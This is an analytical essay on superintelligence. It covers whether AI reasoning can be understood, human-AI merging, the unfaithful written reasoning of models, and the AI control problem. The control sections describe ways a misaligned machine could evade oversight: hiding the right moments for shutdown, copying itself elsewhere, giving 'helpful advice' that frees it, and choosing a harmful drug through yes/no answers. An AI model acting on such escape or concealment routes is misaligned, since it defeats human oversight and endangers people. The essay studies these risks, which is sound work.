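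Teams of a human and a computer did not keep their advantage in chess. The best programs are now so much stronger than any person that a human partner who overrules one is usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where the rules allow players to use computers, nearly all top-level games end in draws. Chess may exaggerate the decline because perfect play probably leads to a draw, leaving little for anyone to add. Scientific research has no such limit. Still, these teams were the best chess players in the world for some years, and they lost that position because the programs improved, even though the humans got no worse.

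People using a language model can do much worse than the model does alone. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what was wrong. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than those who looked for information in their usual way. Some people left out important details when they described the problem to the model, and some overlooked its correct suggestions.

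People can also misjudge how much AI is helping them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, timed 16 experienced programmers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks for which they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Both studies used models much weaker than those of late 2026. The misjudgement is still a reason for caution about the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported, and about any claim that an implant had made someone think more clearly.

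The most relevant figures from 2026 concern how companies divide work between people and AI. Anthropic's estimates of how much research its AI does with little supervision show a trend towards fewer human steps, though they are not a controlled comparison. One would expect this trend from Amdahl's law if a company wants to work faster.

These studies apply only partly to direct neural links. In nearly all of them, a person read an answer and then decided whether to accept it. A neural link might make that decision unnecessary, because the brain is good at combining some kinds of information automatically. For example, when people judge an object's size by sight and touch together, they weight each sense roughly according to its reliability. If a link could use the same mechanism, a merged person might avoid the mistakes about trust that made the hotel-review teams less accurate.

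Nobody has shown that the brain can weight arguments by their reliability as it does sight and touch. It learns how reliable the senses are from constant feedback, as when a hand closes on a cup. Feedback on a difficult piece of reasoning may come years later or never. Even a merged person who weighted everything perfectly would be only half of 1 per cent more accurate than the machine alone if the machine's errors were a tenth the size of their own. A direct link would help more where the person had information that the machine lacked, as the people in the medical study did. But it would have to pick up details that the person had not thought worth mentioning, and present implants respond only to what their users deliberately try to say or do.

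## Whether superintelligent reasoning would be beyond human comprehension

A superintelligence that reasons better than any human might still be able to explain its conclusions, as a teacher can explain ideas that students would never have worked out alone. Whether it could depends partly on what "beyond human comprehension" means. Writers on the singularity use such phrases to make at least four claims.

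| Claim | Familiar example | What would overcome the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| People could not predict its conclusions | An amateur playing a chess grandmaster | Becoming as good as the thinker |
| People could not follow its reasoning in the time available | A thousand-page report on a decision due tomorrow | More time, more readers or a shorter argument |
| People lack its concepts but could learn them | A student who has not yet met calculus | Teaching |
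| No human could ever understand it | A dog and tax law | Nothing, short of a different kind of mind |

The claim that a smarter mind would be hard to predict needs different evidence from the claim that no human could ever understand it. Someone who loses to a chess program every day finds its moves hard to predict, but may easily see why they work once they are played. Popular writing often wrongly infers the second claim from the first.

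### Predicting the conclusions

Yudkowsky's term for the difficulty of predicting a smarter mind is "Vingean uncertainty", after Vernor Vinge. As in his Deep Blue example, a weaker chess player can't reliably predict a much stronger opponent's moves but can predict who will win. The Elo rating system puts a number on that prediction:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the stronger player's lead in rating points. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. An amateur rated 800 points below a program can therefore expect to score about one point in a hundred games, without knowing how any of them will go.

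Yudkowsky compares this with an opponent that moves at random. Its moves are at least as hard to predict, but the amateur would expect to beat it. The amateur's forecast of who will win depends on knowing how skilful the opponent is and what it is trying to do.

The rules of chess define a player's aim, but people would have to learn a superintelligence's aim some other way. If they knew it was trying to cure a disease, they could expect a cure without being able to predict the treatment. If they were wrong about its aim, trusting its ability would only make them more certain of the wrong outcome.

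Vingean uncertainty also has limits. Many of a grandmaster's moves are easy to guess, such as recapturing a queen. And people may understand a move afterwards even if they couldn't predict it, just as a student may be able to follow the proof of a professor's theorem without having been able to predict the theorem.

### Following the reasoning in time

A million words of reasoning takes about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute, or more than a week and a half of full-time work. Difficult reasoning would take longer, because the reader would have to stop to think and reread passages. If a decision that depends on it is due tomorrow, nobody will be able to follow the whole argument in time, even if every sentence is easy.

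A hundred people could split the million words between them and finish reading in 40 minutes, but none of them would know whether the parts fitted together. A summary would be quicker to read, but its readers would have to trust whoever wrote it.

Human reasoning can also be very long. Klainerman says that the proof of black hole stability he contributed to spans many papers and well over two thousand pages. He can think of no more important goal than a shorter proof that shows the essential mechanisms. In mathematics, at least, people often find simpler arguments after the first long one, so length may be a temporary barrier, though that doesn't help when there is no time to wait for the simpler version.

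To follow an AI's reasoning, people also need a readable record of it. Today's AI models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of how a model reached its answer. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, became harder to monitor.

Readable text can also mislead, because a reader can understand every word of a model's reasoning and still be wrong about where its answer came from. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

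People may therefore lose track of how AI systems reason well before anyone builds a superintelligence. This could happen even if the reasoning were simple enough for people to understand, because they can't follow reasoning that the systems don't write down.

### Learning unfamiliar concepts

The best evidence that people can learn concepts from a machine that outperforms them comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game without studying human play, so it may have developed concepts that human players lack. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero's neural network and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

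The network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, z. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, and searched for another list of numbers, v, for which

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at each step. The product v · z measures how strongly a position shows whatever feature v represents. They treated each such v as a candidate concept, and then collected positions that showed it strongly.

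Each candidate concept had to be both teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether this version chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions. To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns from human games.

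Four leading grandmasters took part in the human experiment: Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh, who later became world champion. They first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, then saw AlphaZero's solutions without any explanation in words, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the final stage than in the first.

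This is encouraging, because the grandmasters had spent most of their lives on chess and still learned something from at most a few dozen positions. But there were only four of them, and no comparison group studied ordinary positions, so some of the gain could have come from practice. The researchers had also excluded concepts that the weaker version of AlphaZero failed to learn. The results therefore show that people can learn some of a stronger player's concepts, but not what share they could learn. Learning a few concepts also doesn't give people the skill to use them all at once, and top players who have trained with superhuman programs for years still lose to them.

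Mathematics may soon provide a harder test of whether people can understand AI reasoning. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 claim that some easily defined algebraic expressions are impossible to compute efficiently. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), many of the recent results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (grids of numbers with any number of dimensions). The article suggests that AI is now creating general mathematical tools as well as solving individual problems. Klainerman doubts that AI can invent new concepts. If he is wrong about this case, mathematicians will have new concepts to learn, and the time they need will be better evidence of how well people can follow AI reasoning than a short session of chess puzzles.

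### Whether some ideas are closed to every human

The strongest claim is that no human could ever understand a superintelligence, even with unlimited time and excellent teaching. The usual argument compares people with animals. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a printed version of his NASA talk, observed that most animals can adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. He thought machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would leave the human past as far behind as humans have left the lower animals.

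This part of the comparison is about speed, so it supports only the claim that people would run out of time. Vinge's example of a dog that gains no human insight from a thousand years of fast thinking supports the stronger claim that some minds lack the ability to understand certain ideas.

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts do not allow it to grasp that property. A monkey's mind may be able to grasp things that a rat's cannot, and a human mind may be able to grasp things that a monkey's cannot. McGinn saw no reason to think that the human mind was the first that could grasp everything.

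His own example was the link between brain and consciousness. People can observe their experiences through introspection and brain cells by examining a brain, but neither method reveals both. He argued that people cannot form a concept that covers the connection between them. The connection would not be magical, and a different kind of mind might find it simple.

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He thinks that humans can understand anything that anyone can explain. Applied to superintelligence, his argument runs roughly as follows:

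1. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
2. A human brain, with paper or machines to extend its memory, is universal in this sense.
3. All thinking is computation, including a superintelligence's.
4. A superintelligence could therefore differ from people only in speed and memory, and people can use technology to increase both.

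Deutsch could agree with Vinge that running a dog's mind faster would not produce human insight, since on Deutsch's account a dog's mind is not universal. But Deutsch holds that universality is the only threshold and that human minds have already crossed it, so the two disagree about whether another threshold lies above ours.

The weak point in the argument is the step from carrying out a computation to understanding it. In principle, a patient person with enough paper could do all the arithmetic a language model does to answer a question in Hungarian without learning any Hungarian. Deutsch replies that people are also "universal explainers", who can create any explanation by guessing and criticising their guesses. That may be true, but it is a conjecture with much less support than the universality of computers.

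Deutsch's conclusion is also less comforting than it sounds because people have limited time. Someone who read eight hours a day for 50 years, at 250 words a minute, would read about 2.2 billion words. A longer explanation could be understandable in Deutsch's sense and still be too long for anyone to read in a lifetime.

Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected to the animal comparison because a monkey cannot understand even the questions that people ask, whereas people can state the problems that supposedly lie beyond them. McGinn, for example, can explain what he wants to know about consciousness. There may be other questions that no human can ask, but nobody could give an example of one. Cognitive closure is therefore possible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that people will run out of time.

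Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the animal comparison on the Extropians email list, whose members hoped that technology would take people beyond their biological limits. Hal Finney, a computer scientist, discussed the popular idea that posthumans (beings who have developed beyond humanity) would be to us as we are to insects. He pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand people proves little. A fairer test is whether an insect's simple model of the world works as well for people as for everything else.

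Finney thought the analogy with insects works fairly well. Butterflies avoid large animals, which helps them escape collectors, and lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans. People might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

His argument shows that a lesser mind can know something about a greater one, but such partial knowledge offers little protection. A butterfly's model of people includes nothing about ploughs or insecticides, which affect butterflies more than collectors do.

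In the exchange, Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", which is a more modest claim than his reputation suggests. He left open what the posthuman world would be like and ranked several scenarios by likelihood, while joking that he had no business speculating.

The economist Robin Hanson had hoped for a precise claim to analyse, but complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. Yudkowsky summed up the debate in mock-biblical verse, in which Hanson declares that the singularity will proceed at "a rapid but knowable pace, like all other revolutions".

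Yudkowsky also asked whether a sceptic would accept that the world in a million years would be unknowable to us. Someone who accepts this already believes that progress can exceed human understanding, and disagrees only about when it will. The question is useful for separating unknowability from speed, although people might still be able to learn about a million years of change if they had a guide.

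Another member, Mitchell Porter, said he had settled the matter by flipping a coin, and that a superintelligence "really would be fundamentally incomprehensible to human beings".

### Checking without understanding

People can sometimes know that an argument is right without understanding it. The mathematics that OpenAI published in October 2026 is the largest example so far. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent.

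About 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Human readers, who work much more slowly than the model, have to check the rest. Each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, or some 1,100 hours for all 372. An expert who needed a 40-hour week to check each result would take nearly 15,000 hours, or more than seven years, to check them all.

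OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. A representative told the website Retraction Watch that OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

Shortly after the release, Andrew Sutherland of MIT told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried most about the results without a Lean proof, which were the majority, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

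Even experts have struggled to read some of the papers. A senior colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Lee says in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that she also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, about a high-profile result, and it labelled the result a serious hallucination. Someone who can't follow the argument can't tell whether the public model found a real mistake or failed to follow a stronger model's reasoning.

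So far, the difficulty seems to come more from bad writing than from ideas humans can't understand. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises better exposition and citations in future releases. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, noticed that the papers he looked at had become better at citing other people's work.

A computer can confirm that a proof is valid without confirming that it proves what people think it proves. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came with a paper and a computer-checked proof written in Lean. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the two didn't match. Hansen believes that the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.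 If so, a mathematician who studied the paper would have understood an argument that the computer hadn't checked.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a later result, that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four known fundamental forces. The proof would solve part of another famous open problem. In the fullest human review so far, five physicists examined about a million lines of Lean code to see whether the theorem matched the problem, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. The model also wrote a 1,147-page explanation, which the physicists said they "do not claim to fully understand", Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports.

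*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hard part for the physicists was deciding whether the model had proved the theorem that OpenAI announced. OpenAI's original formal statement was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, still disagrees. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he argues that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI's model proved. A proof checker can't settle this dispute, because both sides can accept every line of the code but disagree about what it means.

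Understanding involves more than confirming that a statement is true and knowing what it means. Klainerman illustrates this with the general equation of the fifth degree. Niels Abel proved that no formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve it. Évariste Galois later explained why, by relating the question to the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's idea transformed algebra. Someone who understands why a result is true can use the ideas in its proof to solve other problems, which a certificate of correctness alone doesn't let them do.

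The experts reviewing another of OpenAI's October results, a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, seem to share this concern. The hypothesis is a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems, and the reviewers include two of the people who proposed it in 1999. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI rivendica tre scoperte scientifiche, c’è anche Kakeya* reports that the reviewers published an open letter asking, among other things, how to preserve the understanding and judgement people need to question such results.

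### When checking is easier than finding

Checking an answer often takes less work than finding it, because finding it can require searching through many possibilities. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, a person could divide it by 2, 3, 5 and each following prime, succeeding on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a single multiplication. The gap grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020 researchers split a 250-digit number into its two prime factors using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing on a single processor core, but any laptop can multiply those factors together in an instant.

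A proof can also take less time to check than to develop. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. But every step has to be checked, because if one step in 10,000 is wrong, a reader who examines 1,000 at random has only a 10 per cent chance of finding it. A computer can check all the steps, so people can concentrate on the statement of the theorem, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

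In such cases a superintelligence could be useful and trustworthy even if nobody followed its reasoning. The same is true when people can test an answer in practice. Doctors used anaesthetics for well over a century without knowing how they worked, because they could see that patients slept through surgery and woke up afterwards.

Checking an answer is much harder when it has to work against every possible response, as with a claim that a chess move wins by force. If the opponent has about 30 legal replies to each move, a five-move plan has to work against around 24 million sequences of replies. Sometimes a short argument rules out most of them, but often the only way to check the plan is to repeat much of the search.

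Long-term plans for a society have this difficulty and others. People, companies and governments respond to what others do, so a 30-year economic plan has to work under a vast number of possible reactions. The results may come too late to correct a mistake, and nobody can rerun the 30 years with a different plan. There is also no agreed formal statement of what the plan should achieve. The committee had to strengthen the statement of a well-studied physics problem, and "a good outcome for the country" is far less precise.

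Reviewers could still catch some errors, for example by comparing the plan's early predictions with what happened. But a plan can do well for five years and fail in the twentieth. A superintelligence might foresee that failure or have planned for it, and the plan's early success would look the same to reviewers either way.

Value judgements are harder still to check, because people don't agree on what would count as a correct answer. Suppose a superintelligence concluded that humanity should stop having children, and supported this with a valid argument. People could confirm that each step followed from the last and still reject the conclusion. They usually accept a surprising theorem once they have checked the proof, but they often treat a terrible moral conclusion as a reason to reject one of the premises, and sometimes they are right. The superintelligence might see moral facts that people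 had missed, if such facts exist, but no outside test could show that it had.

### Whether merging removes the barrier

Merging might seem to solve the problem by making people as intelligent as the minds they want to understand. Michael Lorrey made a version of this argument in the 1998 exchange. He compared the singularity to a horizon that people can never reach, because their view expands as their intelligence grows. People who improved themselves would always regard their own level as "human" and anything beyond it as superhuman.

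Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon rather than a singularity, but he doubted that the result would still be the same person. He compared the change to an embryo growing into a child. The child is in a sense an improved embryo, but it seems odd to say that the embryo has come to understand what the child understands.

Whether merging helps depends on the barrier to comprehension. A direct link would do little about a lack of time if the reasoning still had to pass through the person's attention. A million words of English contain roughly 6 million bits, at about one bit a character. At 50 bits a second, the top of the range that Zheng and Meister found for human activities, a person would still need about 33 hours to take them in.

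The computer half of a merged mind could follow the reasoning and pass only the conclusion to the brain. The biological half would then have to trust that conclusion, much like someone who reads only a summary. Ray Kurzweil would reply that the whole system is the person, so the person would understand even if the brain alone did not. Something similar already happens when people recognise a face, since they cannot follow what their own visual system does. But people have had their whole lives to learn when to trust their eyes, and a newly merged person would have no such experience with the computer half.

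If the barrier is a lack of concepts, merging could help more, especially if the new concepts came with the added computing capacity and spared the person years of study. If human minds are cognitively closed to some ideas, only merging or some other change to the brain would let people understand them.

Any barrier that merged people overcame would remain for everyone else. Unmerged people could not predict what merged people would conclude, would often lack the time to follow their reasoning, and might also lack the concepts. Lorrey expected a range of civilisations to live on the same planet, some of them incomprehensible to one another. Only one person in five would even consider a brain implant, so the unmerged might be a large majority.

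A similar gap in understanding already exists between specialists and the public. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the exchange, had heard people say that nobody fully understands a Boeing 747. He thought that companies were already a kind of superintelligence, and that direct neural links would not guarantee perfect rationality. But the engineers who build an airliner can question one another about the parts they don't understand, and an outsider can train to join them. If some people merged with AI and others did not, society would keep that safeguard only if merged people could still explain their reasoning to the others, and the others could learn enough to challenge it without merging.

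If Deutsch is right, merged people could explain their reasoning to unaltered people, given enough time. They might be better at explaining than a separate AI, because they would remember what it was like not to understand. But Vinge's comparison with the embryo suggests that this advantage might fade as they changed. In the best future he could imagine, the "stay-behinds" who remained unaltered would be treated kindly and perhaps given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". They could not discover that they were not in charge if the appearance was convincing enough.

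## Whether the transition could be controlled

Good claimed that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is close to circular, because people already have much of the control they want over a docile machine. If the machine isn't docile, they have no reason to trust its advice, and they may not understand the advice well enough to find the flaw in it.

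A few years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected machines that design better machines to bring either a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". He also thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. Keeping a machine under control, giving it the right aim and deciding who may build it are separate problems, and solving one may do little to solve the others.

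### Control, alignment and the pace of change

Control is people's ability to steer, correct or stop a system, even when it would otherwise act differently. Alignment is the match between an AI system's aims and what the people it should serve want. Either can exist without the other. A bank can use a time lock on its vault to control a cashier who would like to steal. A devoted king whom nobody can remove is aligned with his subjects as long as his devotion lasts, but they do not control him.

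As an AI gets better at serving people's interests, they can have less say in what it does. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) illustrates this with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it waits until it can pull over safely. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it predicts that exercise would do them good.

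Alignment also raises the question of whose wants should count. Sam Altman said in an interview excerpted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) that he gets nervous when he hears rumours that people think they have sufficiently solved alignment. He asked what should happen if different parts of humanity disagree.

Controlling the transition means controlling how fast AI develops and in what direction. Even if every company could stop its own systems at will, competition could push them all to build more powerful ones sooner than any of them wanted. Alternatively, governments might halt development everywhere while no one knows how to control a superintelligence. This would be safer than the first situation, but only until development resumed.

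### The case against control

*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 warning in which Alan Turing mentioned the simplest method of control. He thought people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But people have to recognise those moments, and a machine that understands its situation has a reason to hide them, because it probably can't achieve its goal, whatever that is, while it is switched off. Switching it off would also achieve little if it had copied itself to computers elsewhere.

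People could confine the machine and let only its answers out. Vinge argued that this would not work, using the example of a captive who thinks much faster than its captors. He thought the captive would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to set it free.

That conclusion depends on the keepers acting on the advice. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) points out that people could isolate a superintelligence completely, but would then get nothing from it. The paper also mentions Yampolskiy's proposed compromise, in which the machine may answer only yes or no. This would prevent it from making a persuasive speech, but the more useful its answers are, the more damage a bad one can do. For example, 20 such answers are enough to pick one drug out of a million candidates, and a hostile machine could pick one that harms patients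 ten years later.

A superintelligence might escape confinement by planning better than people do. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, expect it to win a conflict with humanity as easily as chess programs beat the best human players. The comparison is only partly apt, because both sides in chess start with the same pieces, while humanity would start with all the factories, power stations and armies. A grandmaster who starts with an extra queen should beat even the best program in a slow game. Humanity's advantage shrinks, however, as people put AI systems in charge of those factories, power stations and armies.

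A conflict would also need a reason, and the usual one is that the machine's aims differ from ours, even if it doesn't hate anyone. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of a superintelligence told to maximise happiness in the world, which might find it more efficient to destroy all life and run fast computer simulations of happy thoughts. Developers train today's models on examples and rewards instead of writing out their aims, so they can't check those aims by reading them. This may be why the book's claim, which Ethics Unwrapped quotes, is specifically about a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques".

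Yudkowsky and Soares do not think alignment is impossible, but Adler explains in his review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people may get only one try. Engineers usually learn to make a machine safe by studying its failures, which they can do only if someone survives. They can study failures in weaker systems first, but those systems may behave well partly because they could not succeed by behaving badly.

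Even a small risk adds up if people run it often. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give a formula for the chance of still being in control after a time t:

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

Here p is the chance of permanently losing control on any one occasion, such as the launch of a more powerful system, and τ is the time between occasions. If p is 10 per cent and there is one launch a year, the chance of still being in control falls to half in about 6.6 years. If p is 1 per cent, this takes 69 years with yearly launches and less than six years with monthly launches.

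The formula holds the risk constant from one launch to the next, but people might learn from each launch, or each system might be harder to control than the last. The formula still shows why the pace of the transition matters to someone who cares only about controlling individual systems. Slower launches would keep people in control for longer even if nobody found a better method of control, and would give researchers more time to find one.

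Vinge thought nobody would be able to slow down, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He made the same objection to building rules into the machine. Rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine.

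This is probably the most important part of the case against control, because control could fail for this reason even if people had solved all the technical problems. It is also a claim about human behaviour, and it is sometimes false. Most countries have refrained from building nuclear weapons, and scientists in many countries have not tried to clone a human being, though some could gain from doing so. Vinge left some room for choice. He wrote that people initiate the singularity, and compared its start to an avalanche that a small push can set off, but admitted that perhaps nobody would know where to push.

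Yampolskiy draws the strongest conclusion, that nobody can fully control advanced AI and that the best people can hope for is "safer AI". One of his reasons is that nobody has proved the control problem solvable. That is true, but nobody had proved heavier-than-air flight possible before people flew. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky similarly argues that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky thinks it more likely that the problem is solvable but that nobody will solve it in time.

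Yampolskiy also holds that partial safety does not exist when humanity's existence is at stake. Yet other dangerous technologies are held to numerical limits on risk rather than a guarantee of safety. Engels and colleagues cite American standards of fewer than one death per 100,000 hours for aircraft and less than one damaged core per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor. Extinction would justify a far stricter limit, since nobody would be left to learn from it, but a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would still be much better than a one-in-ten chance.

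The control problem might even slow the development of more powerful AI. Yampolskiy cites the economist Joshua Gans, who argued that an AI faces its own control problem whenever it switches on a more powerful AI with different aims. An AI that understood this might refuse to build its successor. Good had suggested avoiding this refusal by letting a selfish machine improve itself, for example by becoming larger, so that it would have to trust only its future self.

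### A proof about harmful programs

Alfonseca and colleagues tried to settle part of the question mathematically. They asked whether anyone could write a program that inspects other programs and always determines correctly whether they will harm people. Such a program would solve the containment problem, because people could run every program that passed and block the rest.

The proof depends on the halting problem, which Turing showed to be unsolvable in 1936. Some programs finish and others run for ever, and no program can correctly determine which for every program and input. If someone claimed to have written such a tester, a critic could write a program that runs the tester on the program's own code. The program would then run for ever if the tester predicts that it will halt, and halt if the tester predicts that it will run for ever, so the tester would be wrong either way.

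The proof about harm goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a tester, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and always answers correctly whether program R will harm people when it runs on input D.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and run T where it cannot affect the outside world, so that T itself harms nobody.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), that runs T on I and, once T has finished, carries out some procedure that harms people.
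4. If T halts, HaltHarm reaches the harmful procedure. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never gets there. It therefore harms people if, and only if, T halts.
5. Give HaltHarm to the tester. The answer "harmful" means that T halts, and the answer "harmless" means that T runs for ever.
6. The tester would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and every I. Since that is impossible, the tester cannot exist.

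For instance, T could be a program that checks each even number above 2 in turn and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, no such number exists. A perfect harm tester would have to settle the conjecture to decide whether this version of HaltHarm was dangerous.

Alfonseca and colleagues connect the proof to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Predicting its behaviour would then include predicting the behaviour of every program it might run. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem, and that the best anyone can hope for is a small but nonzero error rate.

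The proof is valid, but none of its six steps depends on intelligence, so it applies equally to a tester for phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues say that nobody can prove that opening an app won't lead to nuclear war, and people open apps anyway. They doubt that people could be as relaxed about a superintelligence. This doubt is sensible, but it is based on what a superintelligence might do rather than on the theorem.

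### What the proof leaves open

The theorem rules out a tester that works for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies risks to humanity's survival, points out that people want to know whether particular programs are dangerous. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but anyone can learn a proof of Pythagoras' theorem.

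Alfonseca and colleagues' paper gave an example that has since turned out to support this reply. A "busy beaver" is the simple machine that writes the most symbols before it halts, among all those with a given number of internal states. No general method can identify busy beavers, but people did identify the one with five states after decades of work. When the paper appeared, the best known five-state machine wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and no one had managed to prove that about 40 other machines never halt. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur researchers resolved those remaining cases and produced a computer-checkable proof that the best known machine was the busy beaver.

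Engineers can also design a system so that others can check it. Programmers have proved mathematically that the core of at least one operating system meets its specification. Alfonseca and colleagues reject this approach for superintelligence because it works only for very restricted kinds of program, and a machine meant to end epidemics or poverty would need to deal with the whole world. CSER replies that such a machine would not have to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any computation, but people choose what to compute for reasons, and someone who knows those reasons can predict much of what they do.

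CSER is right that the assumption is too strong, but this may not help much in practice. Today's leading models consist of enormous numbers of learned values that nobody designed to be readable, and nobody can prove that such a model will never deceive its users. A verifiable superintelligence might therefore have to be built quite differently from the AI companies know how to build.

A time limit removes the halting problem, because running a program for a million steps shows whether it halts within a million steps. Even without a limit, every real computer has finite memory and so a finite number of possible states. A machine with 100 bits of memory has about 10^30 states, so if it runs for more steps than that without halting, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. At a billion steps a second, however, the wait could be about 40 trillion years. Limiting a program's running time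 also doesn't limit its consequences, since a program that runs for one second can send an email that starts a war.

People could also refuse to run any program they can't verify. A tester could classify programs as harmless, harmful or unknown, and people could run only those classified as harmless. Such a tester can exist without ever classifying a harmful program as harmless. The theorem implies only that it will sometimes classify a harmless program as unknown. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this solution by definition, because they call a machine containable only if people can block it when it would do harm and allow it otherwise. Their small but unavoidable error rate could therefore consist entirely of harmless programs that people decline to run.

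The rule's drawbacks depend on how much it blocks. If a tester approved only pocket calculators, nobody who obeyed it would get a superintelligence, and the competitors Vinge describes would ignore it. A real tester would also need an exact definition of harm, covering cases such as a medicine that saves a thousand people and kills one. The proof avoids this difficulty by taking a harmful procedure as given.

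### The case for control

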